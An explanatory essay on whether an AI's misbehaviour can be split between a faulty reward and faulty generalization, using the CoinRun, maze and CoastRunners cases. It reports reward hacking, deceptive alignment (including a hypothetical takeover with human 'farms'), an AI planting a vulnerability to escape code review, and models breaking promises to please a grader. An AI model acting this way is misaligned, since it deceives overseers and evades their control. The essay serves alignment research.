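# Can a misaligned behavior be apportioned between objective error and generalization error?

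## What are objective error and generalization error?

Objective error and generalization error are two explanations of why a trained AI system does something its designers did not want. An objective error is a fault in the reward or feedback of the training process, so that it favors something the designers did not want. Much of the literature calls this outer misalignment, reward misspecification or goal misspecification. A generalization error is a bad behavior that the system learned from feedback that was correct on the training data. Its usual names are inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization. (Statisticians use "generalization error" for a model's expected loss on new data. The term does not have that meaning here.)

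People who study a misbehaving system often ask whether the cause was objective error or generalization error. Some also ask how much each contributed, such as whether a failure was 70 percent due to the reward and 30 percent due to the learner. Whether the second question has an answer depends partly on what the person asking wants to know, but a few basic terms need defining first.

### A maze with red doors

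The terms come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example.

An agent, the program that acts, has to find its way through a maze to a door. The reward function, R, scores what happened, giving 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. R is the design objective, the reward actually in use, which may or may not match what the designers had in mind. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next move given what it observes. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, and training searches possible policies for one that earns a high reward. The training distribution is the range of mazes the agent meets during this search and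 how often it meets each kind. In this example, every door in the training mazes happens to be red.

A different reward, R′, equals 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise. If the doors are the only red things in the training mazes, R and R′ give the same score to every path through every training maze. A policy of heading for doors and a policy of heading for red things therefore earn the same reward, and more training on the same mazes will not separate them. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, an agent with the first policy goes to a blue door, while an agent with the second goes just as competently to a red object.

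Which of the two policies the agent learns depends on its inductive bias. This is everything in the learner (architecture, starting weights, optimizer) that determines which policy it learns among those that fit the training data. A network that learns color more readily than shape will probably learn to go to red things. The reward was correct in every training maze, so going to the red object is a generalization error.

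A small change to the story gives an objective error instead. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to leave the maze, and some of the doors open onto cupboards. R is still 1 for any door, so an agent that walks into the nearest cupboard and stops there earns the full reward. The error is in R, and anyone watching could see it in the training mazes, without any blue doors.

### The outer and inner alignment problems

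Hubinger and colleagues introduced the distinction in June 2019 and drew it more narrowly than most people do now. They were writing about learned systems that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Their example of something that isn't an optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does no searching, since its designer did that. They called the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. They called a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is not written by a programmer but is whatever objective training happened to find that performed well.

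This leaves three things that ought to match: the programmers' intention, the base objective and the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the intention and the base objective, which lies between the machine learning system and the people outside it. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues compared this inner gap to human evolution. Natural selection favors genetic fitness, but it produced brains with aims of their own, and a person who decides not to have children does badly by that criterion. They offered the comparison as an evocative analogy and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

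The distinction is still in official use, though mostly without the requirement that the system be an optimizer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways a model can become misaligned. In goal misspecification, the goal that a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The report's example is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In goal misgeneralization, the model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. In philosophy, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also treats reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization as separate concerns.

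In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe a related division from safety engineering, between specifying the desired behavior and building a system that meets the specification. They add that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have, so alignment research in practice deals with behavior. Because the definition of generalization error above refers to learned behavior, researchers can apply it without first locating a goal inside the network.

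### The CoastRunners boat race

The standard case of objective error comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most players of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, understand the goal as finishing quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

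The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

This is a clear case because the behavior earned a high score from the reward that OpenAI had chosen, in the same game on which the agent trained. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), attributes such behaviors to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". It describes the boat's points as a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. OpenAI ran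 the experiment, so its version is probably the better guide, but in both versions the boat could score highly without doing well in the race.

Krakovna and colleagues also note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designers intended. So the learner affects the behavior even when the fault is plainly in the reward. They count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. On that usage, a set of mazes with only red doors is arguably a specification fault too, as is some of what other researchers call misgeneralization.

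The standard example of generalization error is an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the usual place.

In each of these cases, one of the two errors can be ruled out. The usual definitions suit such cases best. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines the inner alignment problem as how to make a model pursue the intended objective "even if the reward function is perfectly specified". That definition describes a generalization error occurring alone, and leaves open what to call a failure in which the reward was faulty and the model also generalized badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says explicitly that designers may specify a goal imperfectly, that the system may then also generalize badly from it, and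 that either problem alone is enough to produce a misaligned agent. The two errors can therefore occur together, but the paper gives no rule for dividing the resulting misbehavior between them.

### Four questions about a mixed failure

Suppose both errors occur in the maze. The designers want the agent to leave by the exit, but R is 1 for any door, including cupboard doors. Every door in training is red, and the learner picks up color more readily than shape. In a new maze with blue doors, the agent walks to a red bucket and stays there. Someone who asks how much of this behavior is due to the reward and how much to the learner could mean any of four things.

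Someone apportioning the behavior might want to know whether each factor was a cause at all. A common test is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. If the reward had been given only for reaching the exit, a policy of heading for red things would often have ended at a red cupboard with a score of 0, and training would have moved the agent away from that policy. If the learner had picked up shape instead, the agent would have gone to a blue door. By this test, both the reward and the inductive bias caused the trip to the bucket. The test gives a yes or no answer for each factor, and *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that causation between particular events is always all-or-nothing. Several philosophers disagree, partly because legal and moral responsibility comes in degrees. Baron and colleagues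 do allow that causes of a general type can differ in strength. For example, smoking can be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in a given population. A claim about how much each factor contributes on average over many training runs may therefore make sense even where the same claim about one run does not.

To ask how much a factor contributed is to ask for its share of the outcome, where the shares add up to the whole. Some outcomes are easy to divide this way. Baron and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio in which three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of one person's liquid pollutes the water, another's evaporates completely, and only a drop of the third's is left. Each contribution is an amount of pollution, so we can say who caused more pollution without supposing that anyone was more of a cause. The corresponding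 quantity is much less obvious for the walk to the bucket, which has no portion that came from the reward or from the network's bias toward color.

We can measure how much difference a factor made by comparing what happened with what would have happened if only that factor had been absent. Baron and colleagues illustrate this with a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. There could have been no fire without oxygen, but there was a decent chance that a careless smoker would have started one without the lightning, so oxygen made the bigger difference. Lightning ranks first, however, on a measure of how close each factor came to being sufficient for the fire, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn, whereas a fire was very likely once the lightning had struck. Baron and colleagues list at least five other proposals for measuring degrees of causation, including closeness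 in time and the amount of some conserved quantity that passes from cause to effect. They see no clear reason to favor one measure over the others.

In the maze, the size of the difference also depends on which outcome we mean. Correcting either the reward or the learner prevents the agent from visiting the bucket. But correcting the learner alone may not get the agent out of the maze, because it may go to the nearest cupboard instead.

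Finally, the person may want to know which factor to change. That depends partly on how difficult each change is and what side effects it has. Oxygen makes a large difference to a forest fire, but removing it isn't a practical way to fight one. In the maze, the easiest step might be to paint some of the training doors blue, which rules out the policy of heading for red things without changing the reward or the learner (the cupboards would remain a problem). Even a firm diagnosis doesn't settle the choice. For the boat race, OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the system could infer a common-sense reward for this one. It also warned that the inference from other games could go wrong. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road hardly matters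 where the stakes are higher, in which case the remedy for an objective error would have introduced a generalization error.

### Sorting and sharing

Classifying a failure as objective error or generalization error requires much less than dividing it between the two. Classification needs only a rule for assigning labels, such as whether the feedback was correct on the training data, and a third category can cover failures that involve both errors. Division requires an outcome that can be measured in amounts, a common scale for faults in a reward and biases in a network, and some reason to prefer one division to another when the two act together.

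If we knew what percentage of a misaligned behavior was due to each error, we could classify it as objective error (100 and 0), generalization error (0 and 100), or both (anything between). We can't work out the percentages from the classification, because "both" fits 90 and 10 as well as 10 and 90. Even for the boat race, which is about as easy to classify as a failure can be, the classification doesn't give us the percentages. To call it 100 percent objective error, we would have to explain why the learner gets no share, when a less capable one might never have found the lagoon.

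## Do the existing definitions classify a failure consistently?

In January 2023 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, published a short quiz about the two labels. In the quiz, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. If programmers judge a pull request useful, they merge it into the software and the system receives a reward. Their judgments are always correct during training. Once deployed, the system builds farms where humans have to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

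In a longer version of the story, the system noticed that it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah had earlier put both versions to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority classified the short version as outer misalignment (objective error), and almost all classified the long version as inner misalignment (generalization error). These answers are not very consistent, because the long version is the short one with more information. Someone who is sure that the long version is a generalization error should answer either "generalization error" or "can't tell" for the short one.

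If the researchers thought the deception unlikely, they could reasonably have called the short version "probably an objective error" and then changed the label when they learned more. One reader of the quiz replied that this was basically how they had reasoned. Shah doubted that it explained most of the answers, because he expected most researchers to find the deception fairly likely from the short version alone. He also reported that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question, so the poll is weak evidence about what researchers think on reflection. The story is still a good test of the written definitions, which don't depend on anyone's first reaction.

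### Rewards in situations that never came up

One definition Shah considered is objective-based. It compares the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they actually use, and the revealed objective, which best describes the system's behavior. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is an objective error, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is a generalization error. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a similar definition in 2019, but they looked for the system's own objective inside the network.

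The definition works well for the boat race, because a program computes the score and anyone can run that program on any behavior. In the pull-request story, people give the reward, and nobody had to decide during training how to reward a useless pull request that a prisoner merges. If the design objective was how well the pull request implements the feature, as a programmer judges it, the farms score badly and the failure is a generalization error. If it was the probability that the programmer merges the pull request, the farms score very well and the failure is an objective error. Both descriptions fit every reward the system received, so we couldn't choose between them even with a complete record of the training.

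In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo (2022) proposes Framing 1, a more practical version of the same test. It places a policy that earns a high reward in training in a new environment without retraining it. If the policy behaves incompetently, its capabilities have failed to generalize, which Ngo doesn't count as misalignment. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the original reward function scores its behavior. A high score means an objective error, and a low score means a generalization error.

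Ngo thinks the distinction makes sense when the environments are fairly similar, such as playing Go against a program and then against a person, or when the reward is fairly general. When the environment changes more, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, even for human evaluators, and the distinction becomes less clear. Yet the systems that worry him most are those that stay competent under large changes.

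Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with whatever produces its reward, is also hard to classify. A tampering system may receive a very high reward for behavior that the untampered function would score very low, so Framing 1 can classify the failure either way. Ngo puts tampering in its own category, whereas Bengio and colleagues say it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. The farms are arguably a case of tampering, since the captive programmers produce the reward.

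### Can a reward that nobody gave explain anything?

Shah agreed with a reader who objected that the label shouldn't change even if we knew what reward the designers would have given in every possible situation. The reader's reason was that a reward the system never received had no influence on the trained model.

The maze with red doors shows how strong this objection is. Two teams could train identical networks on the same mazes, with the same random numbers. One team's program contains R, the reward for doors, and the other's contains R′, the reward for red things. R and R′ agree throughout training, so the two networks receive the same rewards and end up with identical weights. Both then walk to a red object in a maze with blue doors. Both teams wanted an agent that goes to doors, so by the objective-based definition the team with R has a generalization error and the team with R′ has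 an objective error, even though the networks had the same training.

Correcting R′ wouldn't have helped either, unless the team had also changed the mazes. As Shah pointed out, if feedback is wrong only on inputs that never appear in training, correcting it produces the same system.

The objection assumes that a reward function can affect a system only through the rewards the system receives. That is true of the maze agent, but a language model can also read about how its developers score it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about its scoring affect its behavior. They took checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents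 implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A copy of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 percent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. So a model's beliefs about rewards can change its behavior even when it did not learn those beliefs from rewards. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the rewards the model received made it more sensitive to its beliefs about other rewards.

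I don't think this rescues the objective-based definition. The documents were deliberately false, so the grader's real preferences can't have caused the difference between the copies. A false belief about those preferences was enough to cause it. The result does narrow the objection, though. If the two maze teams had been training language models and had left their reward code where the models could read it, the models might have come out different despite receiving identical rewards. We would then have a reason to care about the reward for a situation that never came up, but only because the models had read about it.

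### What counts as good feedback?

Shah's generalization-based definition depends only on the feedback the system actually received, not on hypothetical situations. A failure is an objective error if that feedback was bad, and a generalization error if the feedback was good but the system behaves badly anyway.

This definition requires a standard for good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not rewarding bad ones, both versions of the story are generalization errors, because the programmers did that. But suppose good feedback means rewarding good outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons. Then the long version is an objective error, because the programmers rewarded pull requests that the system had written to deceive them. Almost all the researchers gave the opposite answer. In the short version we can't tell, because we don't know the system's reasons.

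The stricter standard may seem unfair to programmers who can see only the code. Ngo does mention speculative proposals for rewards that depend on a network's internal activations as well as its actions. If these work, more and more failures will count as failures to penalize the wrong activations, and therefore as objective errors. Ngo welcomes this, because he thinks turning a generalization error into a more legible objective error is a useful step towards fixing it. That is reasonable for someone planning future training runs, but less satisfactory for someone classifying a failure from an old one, since the label could change because of a technique that nobody had at the time.

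Steven Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), avoids the problem by restricting the distinction to what he calls behaviorist rewards. These depend only on a system's outward behavior and the state of the world, not on what the system is thinking. Almost every reward function in the reinforcement learning literature is behaviorist, including a reward of +1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing.

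When the reward is behaviorist, Byrnes counts a failure as an objective error if the system was rewarded in training for doing the wrong thing, and as a generalization error if it was rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. For example, a system that avoids getting caught lying behaves just like an honest one as long as its graders catch every lie. Byrnes put both versions of Shah's story under generalization error because the system was never rewarded in training for acting against the programmers' intentions.

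He defends the distinction as a way for developers to know when to stop adjusting the reward. Suppose a reward already tracks exactly how far the system's outward behavior matches what the designers want. Any different behaviorist reward would sometimes reward unwanted behavior or fail to reward wanted behavior, which seems likely to make things worse. The developers would do better to change something else, such as the training environment. This is probably the best argument for keeping the two labels, and it doesn't depend on how a captive programmer's approval should be counted.

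But the argument applies only to behaviorist rewards, which ignore what the system is thinking. If an interpretability tool adjusted the reward based on the system's thoughts, rewarding the right action for the wrong reason would be an error in the reward. Byrnes accepts that the distinction sometimes fails in such cases. He also believes that behaviorist rewards will always make the kind of brain-like AI he studies badly misaligned, so he is defending the distinction for a type of reward he hopes developers will abandon.

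Byrnes describes another difficulty with defining inner alignment as a match between the reward and the system's own estimates of how good its plans are. A system with perfectly accurate estimates would give a very high value to hacking its reward mechanism. Learning to value this so highly would improve its inner alignment by that definition, but no designer would want that.

### Wentworth and Hubinger on birth control

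All these definitions treat the reward and the range of training situations as separate. John Wentworth (2020) combines them in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, with very different results.

Wentworth's example comes from evolution, with reproductive fitness as the objective. Wanting birth control did not reduce our ancestors' fitness, because they had no birth control. It does reduce fitness today. Wentworth concludes that birth control is an outer alignment failure, since evolution optimized for fitness in the ancestral environment and this is a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one. He classifies masturbation as an inner alignment failure. It was available all along and presumably wasted a little effort, so a human fully optimized for the ancestral environment probably wouldn't do it. (One reader questioned the biology, suggesting that it may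 have health benefits.)

The general argument is short. Let π\* be the best policy by the standard used in training:

π\* = argmax E[Σ r]

Here Σ r is the sum of the rewards that a policy receives, E is the average over the training distribution, and argmax picks the policy with the highest average. Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly after deployment. If this policy achieves the highest possible average, then a bad policy scores highest by the training standard, and outer alignment has failed. If it doesn't, the optimizer has failed to find a policy with the highest average. So when the optimizer succeeds, every failure to generalize is an outer alignment failure. This includes deception, because a deceptive system that earns the maximum in training is also a bad policy with the top score.

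The argument is valid, but it depends on E being an average over the training distribution. Ngo objected that training can never cover everything that happens in deployment, so in practice nearly every problem would become an outer alignment problem. Wentworth replied that outer alignment includes finding a training procedure, including an architecture, that handles distribution shift. On this view, much of what others call inductive bias is part of outer alignment.

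In the comments under Wentworth's post, Evan Hubinger replied that his definition of outer alignment concerned only the objective function, and that he had meant an average over all data, including everything the system encounters in deployment. He defined it more formally in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), where an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do something that humans would not judge to be bad or catastrophic. A deceptive model has to act against the objective at some point, so it can't be optimal on all data, and Hubinger therefore never counts deception as an outer failure. By the same reasoning, birth control is a generalization error, because it still reduces fitness in the modern world and evolution had no data from there.

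Wentworth answered that infinite data doesn't settle the matter, because the best policy can depend on the mixture. If the same brain scan sometimes comes from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without, a system has to choose the more common diagnosis, which can differ between training and deployment. Hubinger held that the model should be optimal in the environment it actually encounters. This removes the ambiguity about the mixture, but it requires a reward that applies everywhere in that environment. Hubinger conceded that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that when it isn't, outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept". The human farms are one such case.

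Wentworth later added a note that the dispute had mostly been about definitions. He wrote that, in Hubinger's terms, his argument shows that outer alignment, full optimization and no generalization error are together enough for alignment. This version at least treats generalization error as separate from outer alignment.

The dispute also shows that mixing definitions is risky, because an agent can misbehave while passing common tests of both outer and inner alignment. Shah gave the example of an agent in a grid world whose reward function gives +100 for walking on lava. If there is no lava in training, the reward function encourages good behavior on the training distribution, which passes one common test of outer alignment. If the agent later walks into lava, it is doing well according to its reward function, which passes one common test of inner alignment.

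### Primary causes

Ngo's Framing 1.5 classifies a failure by its primary cause, not by how the original reward function would score the new behavior. The policy isn't trained in the test environment, so its behavior there depends on the rewards it received earlier and on how it generalizes from them. Ngo calls a failure outer if incorrect training rewards primarily caused it, and inner if inductive biases did. He expects more outer failures in test environments that resemble training, and more inner failures in very different ones.

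This answers the objection about rewards that nobody gave. But Ngo describes it as only a rough classification, "since both factors contribute to all actions chosen by the policy". He suggests a more precise version could measure how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehavior. Shah thought asking for the root cause was an improvement, but that it was hard to make precise because there often isn't a single root cause.

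The word "primarily" also means that, to apply this definition to a failure with two causes, we have to compare the causes and decide which was more important. We therefore can't use the label to work out how much each error contributed, because we need at least a rough answer before we can choose the label.

The table applies each definition to Shah's story. The entries for Ngo, Wentworth and Hubinger are inferences from their definitions, since none of them was writing about this case.

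| Definition | Short version | Long version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective-based or Ngo's Framing 1, if the reward is for usefulness | Generalization error | Generalization error |
| Objective-based or Framing 1, if the reward is for merging | Objective error | Objective error |
| Generalization-based, if good feedback means rewarding good outputs | Generalization error | Generalization error |
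| Generalization-based, if the reasons must also be good | Can't tell | Objective error |
| Root cause, or Ngo's Framing 1.5 | Can't tell without comparing the causes | Can't tell without comparing the causes |
| Wentworth, if the system earned the maximum reward in training | Objective error | Objective error |
| Hubinger | Depends on the reward for forced merging | Generalization error, because he counts all deception this way |
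| Byrnes | Generalization error | Generalization error |

Most of the definitions classify a failure consistently, in that the extra information doesn't change the label. None of them changes a label from definite objective error to definite generalization error, as many of Shah's researchers seem to have done. The labels differ between definitions, and between different ways of filling in the same definition.

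More detailed categories don't necessarily help. *A misalignment taxonomy*, a forum post, lists five kinds of inner misalignment and two of outer. In one of the inner kinds, training updates point the network towards something other than the objective. A reader replied that this was definitely outer misalignment. The author conceded that the placement wasn't obvious, and remarked that any failure to generalize can be described as a failure to specify the right training.

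### A failure with both errors

Shah's programmers made no mistakes about the pull requests themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report that Shah co-wrote, describes a similar case in which the programmers do make such mistakes. The system is rewarded for how many of its pull requests they deploy, including any with subtle faults. It learns the goal of getting pull requests deployed. When it later has more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

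The DeepMind report lists this story under both of its headings, incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition, and warns that the two may not be clearly separable. It also says that deceptive alignment requires both errors, along with enough capability to plan. In deceptive alignment, a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal that its designers don't want and works against them to achieve it. A flawed specification rewards some misaligned goal, and the learner's inductive biases affect whether that goal extends to new situations and longer periods. The report describes flawed specifications as very common, but expresses much less certainty that generalization will produce harmful long-term goals.

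Listing both errors seems better than choosing between them. The agent that walked to the red bucket was trained with both a faulty reward and a bias towards color, and correcting either could have prevented the visit. Under Framing 1, we score the visit with R, which gives 0, so the failure is a generalization error regardless of the fault in R. Under the generalization-based definition, we look at the training feedback, which rewarded the agent for entering cupboards, so the failure is an objective error regardless of the bias towards color.

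Byrnes's definition does better here, because we can apply it to separate moments in training. When the agent entered a cupboard and earned a reward, it was doing the wrong thing. It was doing the right thing for the wrong reason when it reached the exit because the exit was red. The definition identifies both errors but doesn't measure how important each was.

Shah raised this problem in a reply to a reader, asking how many pieces of bad feedback it takes before a failure counts as outer rather than inner. We could choose a threshold, such as 10 percent of all rewards, but any number would be arbitrary. It also wouldn't measure how much the bad feedback contributed to the failure. Suppose that only one training maze in a thousand has a cupboard. Correct rewards would then have barely penalized a policy of heading for red things, and the agent would probably have gone to the bucket anyway.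 If half the mazes have cupboards, correct rewards would probably have eliminated that policy. And a network that learned shape more readily than color could receive the same faulty rewards in either case and never go near the bucket.

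## Why can an agent trained on correct rewards still misbehave?

In the maze with red doors, correct rewards did not determine which policy the agent would learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent trained on correct labels to predict whether code is correct. The agent could instead learn to predict which label a human engineer would give, and would then approve faulty code that fools the engineer.

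Researchers have also produced this ambiguity in real agents. Because they control the training, they can change one thing at a time and see which changes make the agent behave well.

### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is for collecting a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A program can generate as many different levels as the researchers want, but the coin is always at the far right, so running to the right earns as much as going for the coin.

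Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video game levels that always had a coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

How often an agent collects the coin is a misleading measure of whether it is seeking the coin, because it can run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin in 59 percent of test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin still collected it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

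The reward was correct throughout. It was also well defined in the test levels, where the agents scored badly on it, so most definitions make this a generalization error. (Wentworth's would make it an outer alignment failure, because running right was among the best policies in the training levels.)

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Rohin Shah co-wrote, reports that even an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level, but anywhere within it, learned to collect coins anywhere. This makes sense, because an agent that runs past a coin gets no reward, so training moves it away from always running right.

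### A third factor

Moving the coin in a few training levels changes the training distribution but not the reward function or the learner (the network and training algorithm). So if we ask whether CoinRun agents misbehave because of the reward or because of the learner, we leave out the training distribution, which is what Langosco and colleagues changed.

We could keep two factors by counting the training levels as part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues do. But a developer who learns that the specification is at fault would still have to find out whether to rewrite the reward or move the coins. Rewriting the reward wouldn't have helped here because it was already correct.

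Changing the learner can also help. The follow-up experiment included an agent that used a different algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), and continued to learn in the test levels without receiving any rewards there. This agent learned to seek the coin. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the learner, because ACE had the advantage of seeing levels in which the coin had moved.

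Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that are necessary for the failure. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to become capable, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but separates from it later. They think both conditions hold in almost every realistic problem, and conclude that the failure depends mostly on whether the learner's inductive biases favor the proxy. Yet their remedy was to change the levels. This is consistent with their conclusion, because the inductive bias selects among the policies that fit the training levels, and moving the coin in some levels leaves fewer policies that fit. But it shows that what researchers consider the main cause of a failure can differ from what they change to prevent it.

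They also found evidence of inductive bias within a single agent. Their agents had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. In all 114 trials, the actor went through the wall and kept moving right. The actor and the critic learned from the same rewards in the same levels, but the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value the wall.

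A little variety in training isn't always enough to prevent misbehavior. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, and gradually enlarged the area near one corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large.

### How rare can the informative levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why a few informative levels may not be enough. It compares a true goal, R, with a proxy goal, R̃. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for R̃ in that level is also optimal for R. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for R̃ falls short of the best possible return on R by more than C. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In CoinRun, a level with the coin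 at the right-hand end is non-distinguishing, and most levels with the coin elsewhere are distinguishing.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β the larger share in deployment. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize average return over the training levels. Real training rarely finds the exact best policy, so the theory assumes only that it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best.

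Theorem 1 applies when returns on both goals lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- is within ε of the best average return on R in training,
- is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and
- falls short of the best average return on R in deployment by more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy. It maximizes the proxy in every level and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for R. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, a share β of the levels are distinguishing, so its average loss is more than βC.

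For example, suppose the coin is out of place in 1 percent of training levels, and training may stop once the agent's average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop with that agent. If the coin is out of place in every deployment level, and the agent loses more than 0.5 each time by ignoring it, its average loss in deployment is more than 0.5.

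The theorem shows only that the failure is possible. Many other policies may also be within ε of the best, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the inductive bias that would select one of them. The theorem also doesn't rule out the failure when α is greater than ε, since a policy that loses only a little in each distinguishing level could still be within ε of the best.

The condition α ≤ ε compares a fact about the training distribution with a fact about the learner. A share of 1 percent is too small for an optimizer with a slack of 2 percent, but might be enough for a more exact one. If ε is 0, a policy that loses any reward in a training level no longer has the best average, even if that level comes up once in a million times. If α is 0, no amount of optimization will select against the proxy. Between these extremes, we could blame the failure on how rare the levels are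 or on how slack the optimizer is, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one description.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three types of maze, where a simulated mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 100 percent. In ordinary training, a program drew levels at random from this fixed mixture.

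| Maze | What earns the reward | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10 percent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | About 1 percent |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys as well as opening chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10 percent |

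Below these shares, the agents did well in non-distinguishing levels and competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones, so their low scores didn't come from a general lack of skill. Two of the mazes also required a higher share than the 2 percent that had worked in CoinRun, which suggests that developers can't rely on a standard amount of variety.

Two further experiments changed something other than the mixture of levels. One trained agents for longer, which should reduce ε. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misbehaving as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough. More training can therefore make up for a shortage of distinguishing levels, but only to a limited extent.

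The other changed how the mouse sees the dish. The mouse observes a stack of grids, each marking where something is. In the main experiments, the cheese had one grid and the dish had six identical ones. When the dish had only one grid, with the mazes and reward unchanged, ordinary training became fairly reliable even with small shares of distinguishing levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the extra grids as a slight inductive bias towards the dish. Someone else might count the observation format as part of the environment. Either way, the 1 percent in the table depends on that format as well as on the mazes, and it would have been lower with fewer grids.

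### Training against an adversary

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to train on regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it could have had there minus the return it expects to get:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

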